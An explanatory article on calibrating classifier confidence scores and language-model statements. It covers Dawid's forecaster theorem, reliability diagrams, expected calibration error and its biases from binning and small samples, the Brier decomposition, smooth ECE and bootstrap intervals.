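# Calibration of classifier confidence scores and of generated statements, and how each is measured

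## What a calibrated confidence score is

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a person or computer program gives as the probability that an answer or statement is right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers or statements are right, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out right, about 30% of those scored 0.3, and so on across the scale.

The idea of calibration is easiest to apply to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Its developers hold back some examples whose categories they already know, run the classifier on them and compare its answers with those categories. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes its own statements in free text. Nobody has labelled these in advance, and whoever checks them afterwards may be mistaken. "Calibrated" means the same thing in both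 settings, but calibration is much harder to establish for generated statements. The definition comes from weather forecasting.

### The weather forecaster

A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a forecaster who states each day the probability that it will rain tomorrow. After a long run of forecasts, we can group those close to 30% and calculate the share that were followed by rain, then do the same for every other value. Dawid called the plot of these shares against the forecasts the forecaster's empirical calibration curve; in machine learning it is usually called a reliability diagram. The forecaster is well calibrated if the curve follows the diagonal.

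This procedure requires only the list of forecasts and the record of rain, not the "true" probability of rain on a particular Tuesday. An earlier proposal had defined that probability as the frequency of rain on all days identical to that one in every relevant respect. Dawid doubted that anyone could pick out such days, or that two forecasters would pick the same ones. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes that weather forecasters can produce reliable probabilities in practice.

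For an event that either happens (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), the definition is:

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p, for every value p that the forecaster uses.

A confidence score is calibrated if, among the cases with score p, the event happens in a share p of them. A user can accept such predictions at face value, as DeGroot and Fienberg wrote in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983). When the observed frequency is plotted against the score, a curve above the diagonal means the scores are too low, and a curve below it means they are too high. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) shows a hypothetical method whose forecasts of 0.5 come true about 57% of the time, so its scores at that point are somewhat too low.

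### From two outcomes to the predicted class

Many classifiers choose among more than two categories, and their users mostly care whether the chosen one is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore defined calibration for the predicted class. The classifier outputs a predicted class Ŷ and a confidence P̂, usually the highest of the probabilities it gives to the classes, and perfect calibration means:

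P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

We expect 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be correct. The formula looks almost the same as the binary one, but the event is now "the classifier's verdict on the email is correct" instead of "the email is spam". A spam score of 0.2 becomes a verdict of "not spam" with confidence 0.8. With two classes, the confidence in the predicted class is therefore never below 0.5, and low and high spam scores, such as 0.2 and 0.8, are grouped together.

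Errors can cancel inside that group. Suppose a filter gives 100 emails a spam score of 0.8, and 90 of them are spam. It gives another 100 a score of 0.2, and 30 of them are spam. Under the binary definition, both scores are ten percentage points too low. Under the predicted-class definition, all 200 verdicts have confidence 0.8. The filter is right about 90 emails in the first batch and 70 in the second, or 160 of 200, so it is perfectly calibrated at 0.8 by this definition. Yet anyone who used the spam score to decide which emails to delete would be working with wrong probabilities.

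A two-class filter that satisfies the binary definition at every score also satisfies the predicted-class definition, but the reverse is not always true. With more than two classes, the predicted-class definition covers only the top score, so the others can be wrong. A classifier that gives 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox" may be right about cats 70% of the time even if the scores for "dog" and "fox" should be swapped.

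### What a claim of calibration has to fix

The claim that a system is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the event, the score, the population of cases and the source of the outcome. Changing any of these can change whether the system is calibrated.

"Rain" is too loosely defined as an event. DeGroot and Fienberg specified at least a certain amount of rain at a given location during a specified part of the day. A forecaster who is calibrated for one millimetre at the airport may be poorly calibrated for ten. Whether the spam filter above is calibrated likewise depends on which of two events the examiner scores.

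It matters which score is being assessed, because a program often produces more than one. A classifier has a raw output and may also have an adjusted one that its developers computed later. A language model has internal probabilities for the words it writes, and it can also state a percentage if a user asks how sure it is. Evidence that one of these scores is calibrated is not evidence that the other is.

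Calibration depends on the population over which it is measured. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on 200 days and it rains on 60 of them. Over the year, he is calibrated at 30%. But 100 of those days fall in summer, with rain on 10, and 100 fall in winter, with rain on 50. Anyone who relies on him only in winter gets forecasts that are 20 percentage points too low. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the data used for training, for fitting a correction and for the final test all come from the same distribution.

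Finally, measuring calibration requires a record of what happened. For rain, the record comes from a gauge. If the gauge misses one rainy day in five, it will show rain on only 24% of the days for which a perfectly calibrated forecast gave a 30% chance. For an image classifier, the record is the label that an annotator attached to the picture. For generated text, a judge, which can be a person, a program or a second language model, decides whether a statement is right, and this verdict is called the correctness label.

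### Who may choose the test cases

Dawid's main result concerns how an examiner may select the population of cases. The forecaster is assumed to be coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so no set of bets at odds he considers fair can guarantee him a loss. Each day he gives a probability for the next day's event, using everything he knows by then, including whether his earlier forecasts came true. The examiner may pick test days by any rule, provided that the decision to include a day uses only information available before that day's outcome.

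Let p_k be the share of the selected days, up to day k, on which the event happened, and let π_k be the average forecast on those days. The theorem is that a coherent forecaster gives probability one to the claim that p_k − π_k shrinks to zero if the examiner goes on selecting days without end. The forecaster therefore expects to pass every such test.

The forecast is the forecaster's probability for the outcome, so on any single day his expected value for the outcome minus the forecast is zero. The examiner's rule uses only information the forecaster also has, so including a day does not change his expectation. The differences on the included days therefore each have an expected value of zero, and their average approaches zero in the long run.

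The examiner can choose many different sets of days to check. The days with a forecast near 30% give one point on the calibration curve, but the days that follow a rainy day can be a harder test. Dawid described a forecaster who treats rainy days as independent events with a fixed unknown chance, and who therefore forecasts something very close to the share of rainy days so far. If that share settles at 30%, so do his forecasts, and he appears calibrated on the curve. But suppose that wet days cluster, with rain on 60% of the days after rain and on about 17% of the days after a dry day. He still forecasts 30% on the days after rain, which is half the actual rate, so he fails the harder test.

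The forecaster may even choose the events himself. In Dawid's example, a forecaster names a temperature range each day that he believes has a 75% chance of containing tomorrow's maximum in Denver. The theorem still applies because he chooses each range before he learns the temperature, so he expects 75% of his ranges to contain the maximum. Language models also produce the statements on which people test them, and this does not by itself rule out calibration.

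Calibration can't be measured reliably on cases selected by their outcome. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days with a 30% forecast, so the forecasts are calibrated. An examiner who keeps only the dry days finds no rain, and the forecasts appear 30 points too high. Partial selection also distorts the result. If a station files a report for every rainy day but only half of the dry ones, the file contains 30 rainy days and 35 dry ones, and rain appears to follow a 30% forecast 46% of the time. Chatbot answers collected from user complaints have the same problem, because wrong answers are more likely to be included than right ones.

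### Why coherence is no guarantee

The theorem is about what the forecaster expects, which may differ from what happens. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent, but their forecasts will be wrong within days.

The theorem also depends on feedback. Earlier work on calibration had used lists of unrelated questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower or the freezing point of mercury, which a person answers without learning the results along the way. That person may reasonably suspect that their errors will all lean the same way, because the same misconceptions shaped every answer, and then nothing ensures that the errors cancel. A language model that answers a fixed list of quiz questions without feedback after each one is in the same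 position, unlike the weather forecaster.

Dawid found his theorem troubling. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to his own long-run miscalibration, and he cannot correct his forecasts in response to a bad record without becoming incoherent. Dawid thought it doubtful but possible that a set of beliefs could avoid this problem by staying calibrated whatever the weather did.

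Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no method of forming beliefs is calibrated against every possible sequence of events. For any coherent forecaster, he constructed a climate in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, when the forecaster says 70%, the chance of rain is 30%. Forecasts of 50% or less follow a different rule, but the chance of rain still never equals the forecast. Among days with the same forecast, the share of rainy days therefore approaches a number other than the forecast. Such a climate is artificial, but one counterexample of this kind is enough for the proof.

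Dawid noted that the dilemma mostly disappears for a computer program. Nobody regards a statistical system for medical diagnosis as infallible. Its users apply it while it seems to work and modify or discard it once its predictions conflict with recorded outcomes. Its calibration has to be measured case by case and for each population.

### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster can be calibrated without helping anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Suppose it rains on 30 days in every 100. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated because his forecast matches the frequency of rain, but he gives rainy and dry days the same score. His forecasts lack discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to cases in which the event happens. We can measure discrimination by drawing a rainy day and a dry day at random and finding how often the rainy day had the higher forecast, counting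 ties as half. All three forecasters below are perfectly calibrated over the same 100 days.

| Forecaster | Forecasts and results | Rainy day ranked above dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% on 100 days (30 rainy) | 50% |
| Moderately informed | 10% on 50 days (5 rainy); 50% on 50 days (25 rainy) | 74% |
| Perfect | 0% on 70 days (none rainy); 100% on 30 days (all rainy) | 100% |

Among calibrated forecasters, DeGroot and Fienberg called the constant forecaster the least refined and the perfect forecaster the most refined. They defined one calibrated forecaster as at least as refined as another if adding a suitable kind of random noise to the first's forecasts could produce the second's. Roughly, the more refined forecaster spreads its probabilities further towards 0 and 1 while staying calibrated.

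A classifier can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. Naeini and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, on simulated data that suited it. It was right on 99% of the test cases, but its scores differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 14 percentage points. Their proposed method for adjusting the scores after training reduced that gap to about zero without changing the accuracy.

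Rewarding forecasters for calibration alone therefore encourages them to be vague. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, argued that in the short run a forecaster scored on calibration has an incentive to ignore evidence he has and use the more predictable frequency in some larger class of cases. For example, he sees a storm front coming and believes that rain is 90% likely, but announces the usual 30% because the average is safer for his record. Foster and Hart (2022) pointed out that a forecaster can always make his calibration score as small as he likes, so the way to identify expertise is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, which also rewards informative forecasts. This is compatible with Oakes's result, which requires the climate to respond to a forecast fixed by the forecaster's beliefs, because a forecaster who picks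 his number partly at random has no such fixed forecast.

### From the Weather Bureau to neural networks

The Brier score is also the starting point of the modern literature. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sought a way to grade forecasters at the United States Weather Bureau that would not tempt them to misstate their beliefs. He also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts. Allan Murphy and his co-authors developed the evaluation of probability forecasts in meteorology through the 1960s and 1970s. DeGroot and Fienberg then generalized the theory by proving that the overall score under any proper scoring rule (one under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating his real probabilities) splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Machine learning researchers approached the subject from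 the practical side. The outputs of support vector machines are not probabilities, so Platt (1999) fitted an S-shaped curve to convert them. Naeini and colleagues, still working with two classes, compared several such conversions using the expected calibration error, an average gap between scores and frequencies. Guo and colleagues extended that measure to the predicted class and applied it to the large neural networks of 2017. Most later work on classifiers uses their version of the definition.

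### Terms for language models

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes each token's probability of coming next, called the next-token probability. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Each step is a classification in the sense of Guo and colleagues. The classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and in a text someone has already written, the label is the token that came next. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. This is the model's probability that the text continues with "Canberra", not that Canberra is the capital, because a truthful text could continue with "a planned city" instead.

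A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Most models the public uses have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the base model further on examples of instructions being followed, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good results. Post-training changes the next-token probabilities, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the chatbot built from it.

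A longer answer can be partly right and partly wrong, so it needs to be assessed in smaller units, such as atomic claims. An atomic claim is a short statement that carries one piece of information. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: the place of birth, the year of birth and the number of prizes. A judge can label each claim right or wrong, and each can have its own confidence score.

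A statement can be "right" in two senses. It is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if it is supported by the source text the model was given, such as an article to summarise. If the article mistakenly says that Curie was born in Kraków, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false. If the summary says "Warsaw" instead, the claim is true but the article doesn't support it. A score of 0.9 for that claim could then be a very good estimate of the probability that it is true, but far too high as the probability that the article supports it.

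## Measuring a classifier's calibration on held-out labels

Measuring a classifier's calibration requires a set of held-out labelled cases and some simple arithmetic. The result is easy to misread because the most popular summary number depends on how the evaluator groups the scores and on the number of cases.

### Setting cases aside

Before training, the developers draw a random sample of labelled cases from the population the classifier will be used on, and keep it out of the training data. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) includes this independence from the training data in its definition of the measurement.

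Calibration should be measured on cases the classifier was not trained on. A large neural network can fit its training cases almost perfectly, giving the correct category a score near 1 and being right nearly every time. According to *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), networks are often very well calibrated on their training cases throughout training. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.99 on its training photographs and gets 99% of them right. On new photographs, its confidence might fall only to 0.95 while its accuracy falls to 75%. Measurements on the training photographs would not show this gap of 20 percentage points. In the extreme case, endless training pushes every confidence score to 1, so the average gap on new cases equals the error rate.

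The same paper treats calibration error on new cases as the sum of calibration error on the training cases and the difference between the two. In its experiments, that difference was no larger than the drop in accuracy from training cases to new ones. A network that is about as accurate on new cases as on training cases should therefore be close to calibrated on both.

Held-out cases stop being held out once developers use them to make decisions. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, split 50,000 held-out photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They used 20,000 to adjust a network's scores, 5,000 to choose the groups and 25,000 to measure the result. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set aside a fifth of the same photographs for adjusting scores. When they later tested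 on blurred and pixelated copies, they excluded copies of the photographs they had set aside.

### Grouping the scores and drawing the diagram

For each held-out case, the examiner records the confidence in the predicted class and an outcome, 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Take a classifier that sorts photographs and uses only three confidence scores. On 100 held-out photographs it gives these results:

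| Confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

Most classifiers give almost every case a different score, such as 0.9312 or 0.9347. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so comparing confidence with accuracy requires grouping cases with similar scores. The usual method divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, often 10 or 15, and calculates the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin.

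A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. In the example, the points for 0.95 and 0.75 lie below the diagonal, so those scores are too high. The point for 0.55 lies above it, so that score is too low. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) trace such diagrams to tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920.

A reliability diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, as Guo and colleagues pointed out, so it needs a histogram of the scores next to it. The diagrams in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) have two overlaid histograms, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and a cross at the average confidence and average accuracy. In the example, the cross would be at a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.77.

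Each point also needs an interval. Wilson's interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, is 76% to 94% for the group at 0.95, 52% to 83% for the group at 0.75, and 39% to 78% for the group at 0.55. Only the first narrowly excludes the stated confidence. If the true probability were 0.95, six or more errors in 50 cases would still happen about 4% of the time.

### Averaging the gaps

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

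ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n the total, acc_b the share right and conf_b the average confidence. For the example, this gives

0.50 × 0.07 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.060.

On average, the scores differ from their group's accuracy by six percentage points. The vertical bars around the difference remove its sign, so the ECE is the same whether the scores are too high or too low.

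The signed gap is the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, here 0.81 − 0.77 = 0.040. Unlike the ECE, it keeps the direction of the error, so a positive value means that the classifier is overconfident on the whole. It is smaller than the ECE here because the classifier is underconfident in the group at 0.55, which offsets part of the overconfidence elsewhere. The signed gap can therefore be zero even when there are large errors at both ends of the scale.

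For uses where poor calibration in one part of the scale could do serious harm, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the example it is 0.07. A single case can change it greatly, because a bin with one case counts as much as a bin with a thousand. If we add one photograph with a confidence of 0.65 and a wrong prediction, the maximum calibration error rises from 0.07 to 0.65, while the ECE rises from 0.060 to 0.066.

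### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence score and outcome. It requires no bins, and lower values are better. A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total here is 16.75, of which the six errors in the top group contribute 5.4. Dividing the total by 100 cases gives a Brier score of 0.1675.

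A Brier score on its own is hard to interpret because it mixes calibration with other things. Allan Murphy published a way of separating them in 1973. If *a* is the overall accuracy, then

Brier score = a(1 − a) − Σ (n_b / n)(acc_b − a)² + Σ (n_b / n)(conf_b − acc_b)²

The opening term, the uncertainty, is what a forecaster would score by giving every case the overall accuracy as its confidence. With 77 right out of 100 it is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771. The term after the minus sign, the resolution, measures how far the accuracies of the groups lie from the overall accuracy, and it lowers the score because it reflects a real ability to separate easy cases from hard ones. The final term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a high value is bad. In the example:

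0.1771 − 0.0133 + 0.0037 = 0.1675

The split is exact when all cases in a group have the same score, as they do here. With wider bins, the differences between scores within a bin leave a small remainder.

If we replace the three scores with a single confidence of 0.77 for every photograph, the ECE falls to zero because 77% of the predictions are right. However, the resolution also falls to zero, and the Brier score rises to 0.1771. If we instead keep the three groups and change their scores to 0.88, 0.70 and 0.60, the ECE is still zero, and the Brier score is better than the original.

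| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.060 | 0.1675 | 0.672 |
| 0.77 for every case | 0 | 0.1771 | 0.500 |
| 0.88, 0.70 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.1638 | 0.672 |

Both zeros understate the calibration error, because we chose the new scores using the same outcomes we then measured them against. On new photographs, neither would be exactly zero.

The last column gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures discrimination by comparing each right prediction with each wrong one, just as we compared rainy days with dry ones. The example has 77 right and 23 wrong predictions, which makes 1,771 pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in 916 of them, and 549 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (916 + 274.5) / 1,771 = 0.672. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten would ruin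 the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

A lower ECE is also a poor reason for preferring one classifier to another. Minderer and colleagues compared two image classifiers from the same family. One had an error rate eight percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. They assumed that a user can decline to rely on a low-confidence prediction for a fixed penalty, as a doctor might by examining the image herself. The more accurate classifier had a lower total penalty for errors and declined predictions as long as the user declined no more than about 70% of the predictions. Other penalties could favour the better-calibrated classifier, but the 0.009 difference in ECE is very small compared with the eight-point difference in accuracy.

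### How the bins change the answer

In the example, the scores formed natural groups. Suppose the examiner instead uses equal-width bins, each including its upper boundary. With five bins, the three scores fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.060. With four bins, the ECE drops to 0.040 for the same classifier and photographs, because the bin from 0.50 to 0.75 contains both lower scores. The 50 cases in that bin have an average confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.66, a gap of only 0.01.

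The drop comes from cancellation. The scores of 0.75 were five points too high and those of 0.55 five points too low, and averaging them in one bin hides both errors. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can never make a classifier look worse than it is, but can make it look much better. For any set of bins, they constructed a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for the effect in a real network whose ImageNet scores they had already adjusted. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, and with finer bins it was at least twice as high. (They used the square root of the average squared gap here, and found the same pattern with the ECE.)

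The placement of bin boundaries matters more when scores cluster at a few values. In an experiment in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Most of its scores were at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. Its ECE with 10 bins, where 95 and 100 share a bin, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms from its ECE with 20 bins, where they are separate.

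Even without bins, the ECE can jump when the scores barely change. If half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs, a classifier that gives every photograph a 0.5 probability of showing a cat is perfectly calibrated. If the scores change to 0.501 for each cat and 0.499 for each dog, every photograph scored 0.501 is a cat and none scored 0.499 is, so the gap between score and frequency is 0.499 in both groups. The true ECE is therefore discontinuous, rising from 0 to 0.499 when each score moves by 0.001. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly where these jumps occur. A binned ECE would miss the change if both scores fell into one bin and would show all of it if a bin boundary ran between them.

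More data would not, in general, reveal the true ECE. Finding it requires knowing, for example, how often predictions with a score of exactly 0.9312 are right, and when scores can take any value, every case may have a different score. The examiner must therefore assume that cases with similar scores have similar accuracies. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, make this limit precise for the squared form of the error. If the scores can take every value in some range around 0.5, then however large the sample, every estimator has some population on which its average estimate is off by about 0.125.

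### Small samples push the ECE up

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 20 test cases a confidence of 0.8. We expect 16 to be right, but chance will often make it 14 or 18, and either result counts as a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the sign of each gap, so chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel. The average gap in a bin like this one is about 0.07, although the true gap is zero. Quadrupling the number of cases to 80 roughly halves the average gap, to about 0.036.

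By the same calculation, if the worked example's three scores were perfectly calibrated, a sample of 100 photographs divided in the same way would still have an ECE of about 0.049 on average. The measured 0.060 is only slightly higher, so reading it as "wrong by six points on average" would treat chance variation as a defect of the classifier.

An examiner can check this for any classifier by simulation. She keeps the scores, draws a random outcome for each case as if its score were the true probability, and calculates the ECE. After a thousand repetitions, she knows what ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated classifier with these scores and this many cases.

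Adding bins makes the problem worse because each bin then holds fewer cases. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that choosing the number of bins involves a trade-off, since few bins hide real gaps between confidence and accuracy and many bins produce false ones. A binned ECE can therefore be too low or too high, and there is no way to tell which from its value alone.

The number of bins can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are larger when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%. In a calibrated bin of 20 cases, the average gap is 0.088 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.036 at 0.95. A less accurate classifier therefore tends to have a higher ECE even if it is just as well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for a family of image classifiers whose scores they had adjusted by temperature scaling,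 a correction that uses a single number. The points lay close to a straight line, but whether the line rose or fell depended on the number of bins. A researcher could have concluded from the same data that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated or that they are worse calibrated.

### Equal-count bins

The scores of modern classifiers cluster near 1, so with bins of equal width, most cases land in the last few bins and the rest are nearly empty. The simplest remedy is to give each bin the same number of cases. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of bin on simulated data modelled on the scores of real image classifiers, for which they knew the true calibration error. Bins with equal counts consistently gave estimates closer to the true error.

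They also proposed choosing the number of bins by adding equal-count bins until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. This assumes that a dip is more likely to be noise than a real feature of the classifier. Researchers now use this "sweep" method for language models, for example in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). The method will give misleading results if accuracy really does fall somewhere as confidence rises.

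Where scores are rare, equal-count bins have to cover a wide range of scores, and errors within a bin can cancel. The bin boundaries also differ between classifiers, so two diagrams may not line up. The upward bias remains too. Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-count bins on 40,000 photographs, or 400 per bin, which is more than is usual in the field. Even with that many, a perfectly calibrated bin at 0.8 shows an average gap of about 0.016.

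### Subtracting the expected noise

We can also estimate how much of the error is due to chance and subtract it. Meteorologists devised a correction of this kind for the average squared gap, and Kumar and colleagues showed how much data it saves. For a bin with n_b cases, the corrected squared gap is

(conf_b − acc_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)

The part after the minus sign estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce. In the group at 0.95, the squared gap is 0.0049 and the correction is 0.0022, which leaves 0.0027. In the group at 0.75, the correction of 0.0072 is larger than the squared gap of 0.0025, and in the group at 0.55 the correction is larger still. The weighted total is −0.0021, compared with 0.0037 before the correction. A true squared error can't be negative, so this result means that the gaps in the example, taken together, are no larger than chance would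 produce.

With the uncorrected formula, the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error to within half its true value grows in proportion to the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues proved that with the corrected formula, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. Going from one bin to 100 therefore takes about ten times as many cases with the corrected formula, compared with a hundred times as many with the uncorrected one. They also tested both formulas on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, by taking samples from 7,000 held-out images and comparing each estimate with the value for all 7,000. The corrected estimates came closer, especially with small samples or many bins.

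The correction removes only noise and cannot recover errors that have cancelled within a bin, so it is safest for classifiers that use a limited set of scores. It also applies to squared gaps, and for the ECE Kumar and colleagues could offer only an approximate version without a proof. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the sweep method was off by about 30% less on average than a corrected ECE, and it varied less from sample to sample. A small corrected value also doesn't mean that a classifier would pass a statistical test of perfect calibration. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, compared corrected values with the results of such a test for several image classifiers and found no clear relation between the two.

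### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran replaced the bins with a moving average. At each point on the scale, they average the difference between outcome and score over all the cases, using bell-curve weights so that cases with scores closest to that point count most. They then average the absolute values of these results across the scale, giving more weight to regions with more cases. Because there are no bin boundaries to cross, a small change in a case's score changes the final result only slightly.

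The result depends on the width of the bell curve. A wider curve lets more errors cancel and never makes the result larger. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the width that equals the result it produces, and they proved that there is exactly one. If the smooth ECE is 0.02, the curve's width is also 0.02. This rule keeps the examiner from choosing a width to make the classifier look better calibrated.

For the cats and dogs scored 0.501 and 0.499, the smooth ECE is about 0.02, compared with a true ECE of 0.499. The low value is appropriate because moving each score by 0.001 would make the classifier perfectly calibrated. In general, the smooth ECE is at least half the smallest average change in the scores that would make them calibrated, and at most twice the square root of that change. For a change of 0.01, these bounds allow any value from 0.005 to 0.2, so two classifiers with different smooth ECEs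 may be equally far from calibration.

The smooth ECE also measures a different quantity from the ECE and is usually smaller. On one dataset in Błasiok and Nakkiran's paper, the ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and the smooth ECE was 0.138, so an ECE from one paper should not be compared with a smooth ECE from another. For scores with only a few possible values, such as Finnish rain forecasts in steps of 10%, Błasiok and Nakkiran consider one bin per value a very reasonable choice. The three-score classifier is the same kind of case. According to *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), the smoothed diagram also leaves out how informative the scores are, which makes it hard to choose between two methods that both bring the curve close to the diagonal.

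Several other proposals avoid bins. Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by score, subtract the score from the outcome for each, and multiply each difference by its neighbour's. If the scores in some region are all too high or all too low, neighbours tend to err in the same direction and the products are positive on average. If the scores are calibrated, the products average out to zero. This estimate cannot systematically exceed the true squared error, but it can miss errors that change direction very rapidly along the score scale. *V-ECE* (2026) trains a second classifier to predict the outcome from the score. For the ordinary ECE, this classifier only has to determine whether the true frequency is above or below the score. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) plots the running total of outcome minus score. A steady slope in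 the plot reveals a region of miscalibration, and the method requires no choice of width.

### Bootstrap intervals

All these numbers come from a sample, so each needs a confidence interval, usually calculated with the bootstrap. The examiner draws 100 cases at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She recalculates the statistic and repeats the process about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the signed gap of 0.040 in the example, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.12, so the classifier may be anywhere from four points underconfident to 12 points overconfident.

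Bootstrapping requires only extra computing time, but it does not remove bias. Each resampled set has the chance gaps of the original sample plus new ones, so its ECE tends to be even higher. Because of this bias, and because an ECE cannot fall below zero, an interval from 0.04 to 0.13 would not rule out perfect calibration. The simulation with artificial outcomes is a better way to check for perfect calibration. Related cases should also be resampled together. If a test set contains ten scans from each patient, the examiner should draw patients instead of scans, or the interval will be too narrow.

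### What to report

Any calibration report has to specify the event, the score, the population and the source of the labels. The source matters because wrong labels shift all the calibration measurements. The report should also state whether anyone had used the test cases to train the classifier, adjust its scores or choose between versions of it.

The reliability diagram should show the number of cases and an interval for each point. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of bins, the rule for placing them and the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on the same scores. Reporting the ECE for two or three bin counts takes one more line and shows whether a comparison depends on that choice. Adding the signed gap shows the direction of the error. Accuracy, AUROC and the Brier score, reported alongside the Brier score of a constant forecast, help identify a classifier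 that is calibrated but useless. Minderer and colleagues also recommend considering accuracy and calibration together because the set of classifiers that no other classifier beat on both measures rarely changed with the binning method, even when the ranking by ECE did.

The number of cases matters most. If the worked example had 1,000 photographs with the same proportions correct, the ECE would still be 0.060, but a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of only about 0.015. The interval for the signed gap would run from about 0.015 to 0.065, so the examiner could conclude that the classifier is overconfident.

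## How training on labels shapes a classifier's confidence

Developers train a classifier to predict which label a case carries, and a calibration test later checks the same event. Training therefore tends to push the scores toward the observed frequencies, although they can fail to match in several ways.

### A loss that rewards true probabilities

Most training minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy. The classifier gives each category a probability, and the loss for one training case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled category. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss.

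Suppose a classifier cannot tell the photographs in some group apart, and 70% of them carry the label "cat" and 30% "dog". If it gives "cat" the probability q for all of them, the average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average log loss is 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.76 for q = 0.9 and 0.61 for q = 0.7, the true share. Because its minimum lies at the true share, the log loss is a proper scoring rule, also called a proper loss, like the squared error behind the Brier score. Accuracy doesn't single out the true share, because every q above 0.5 gives the same prediction, "cat", and so the same accuracy.

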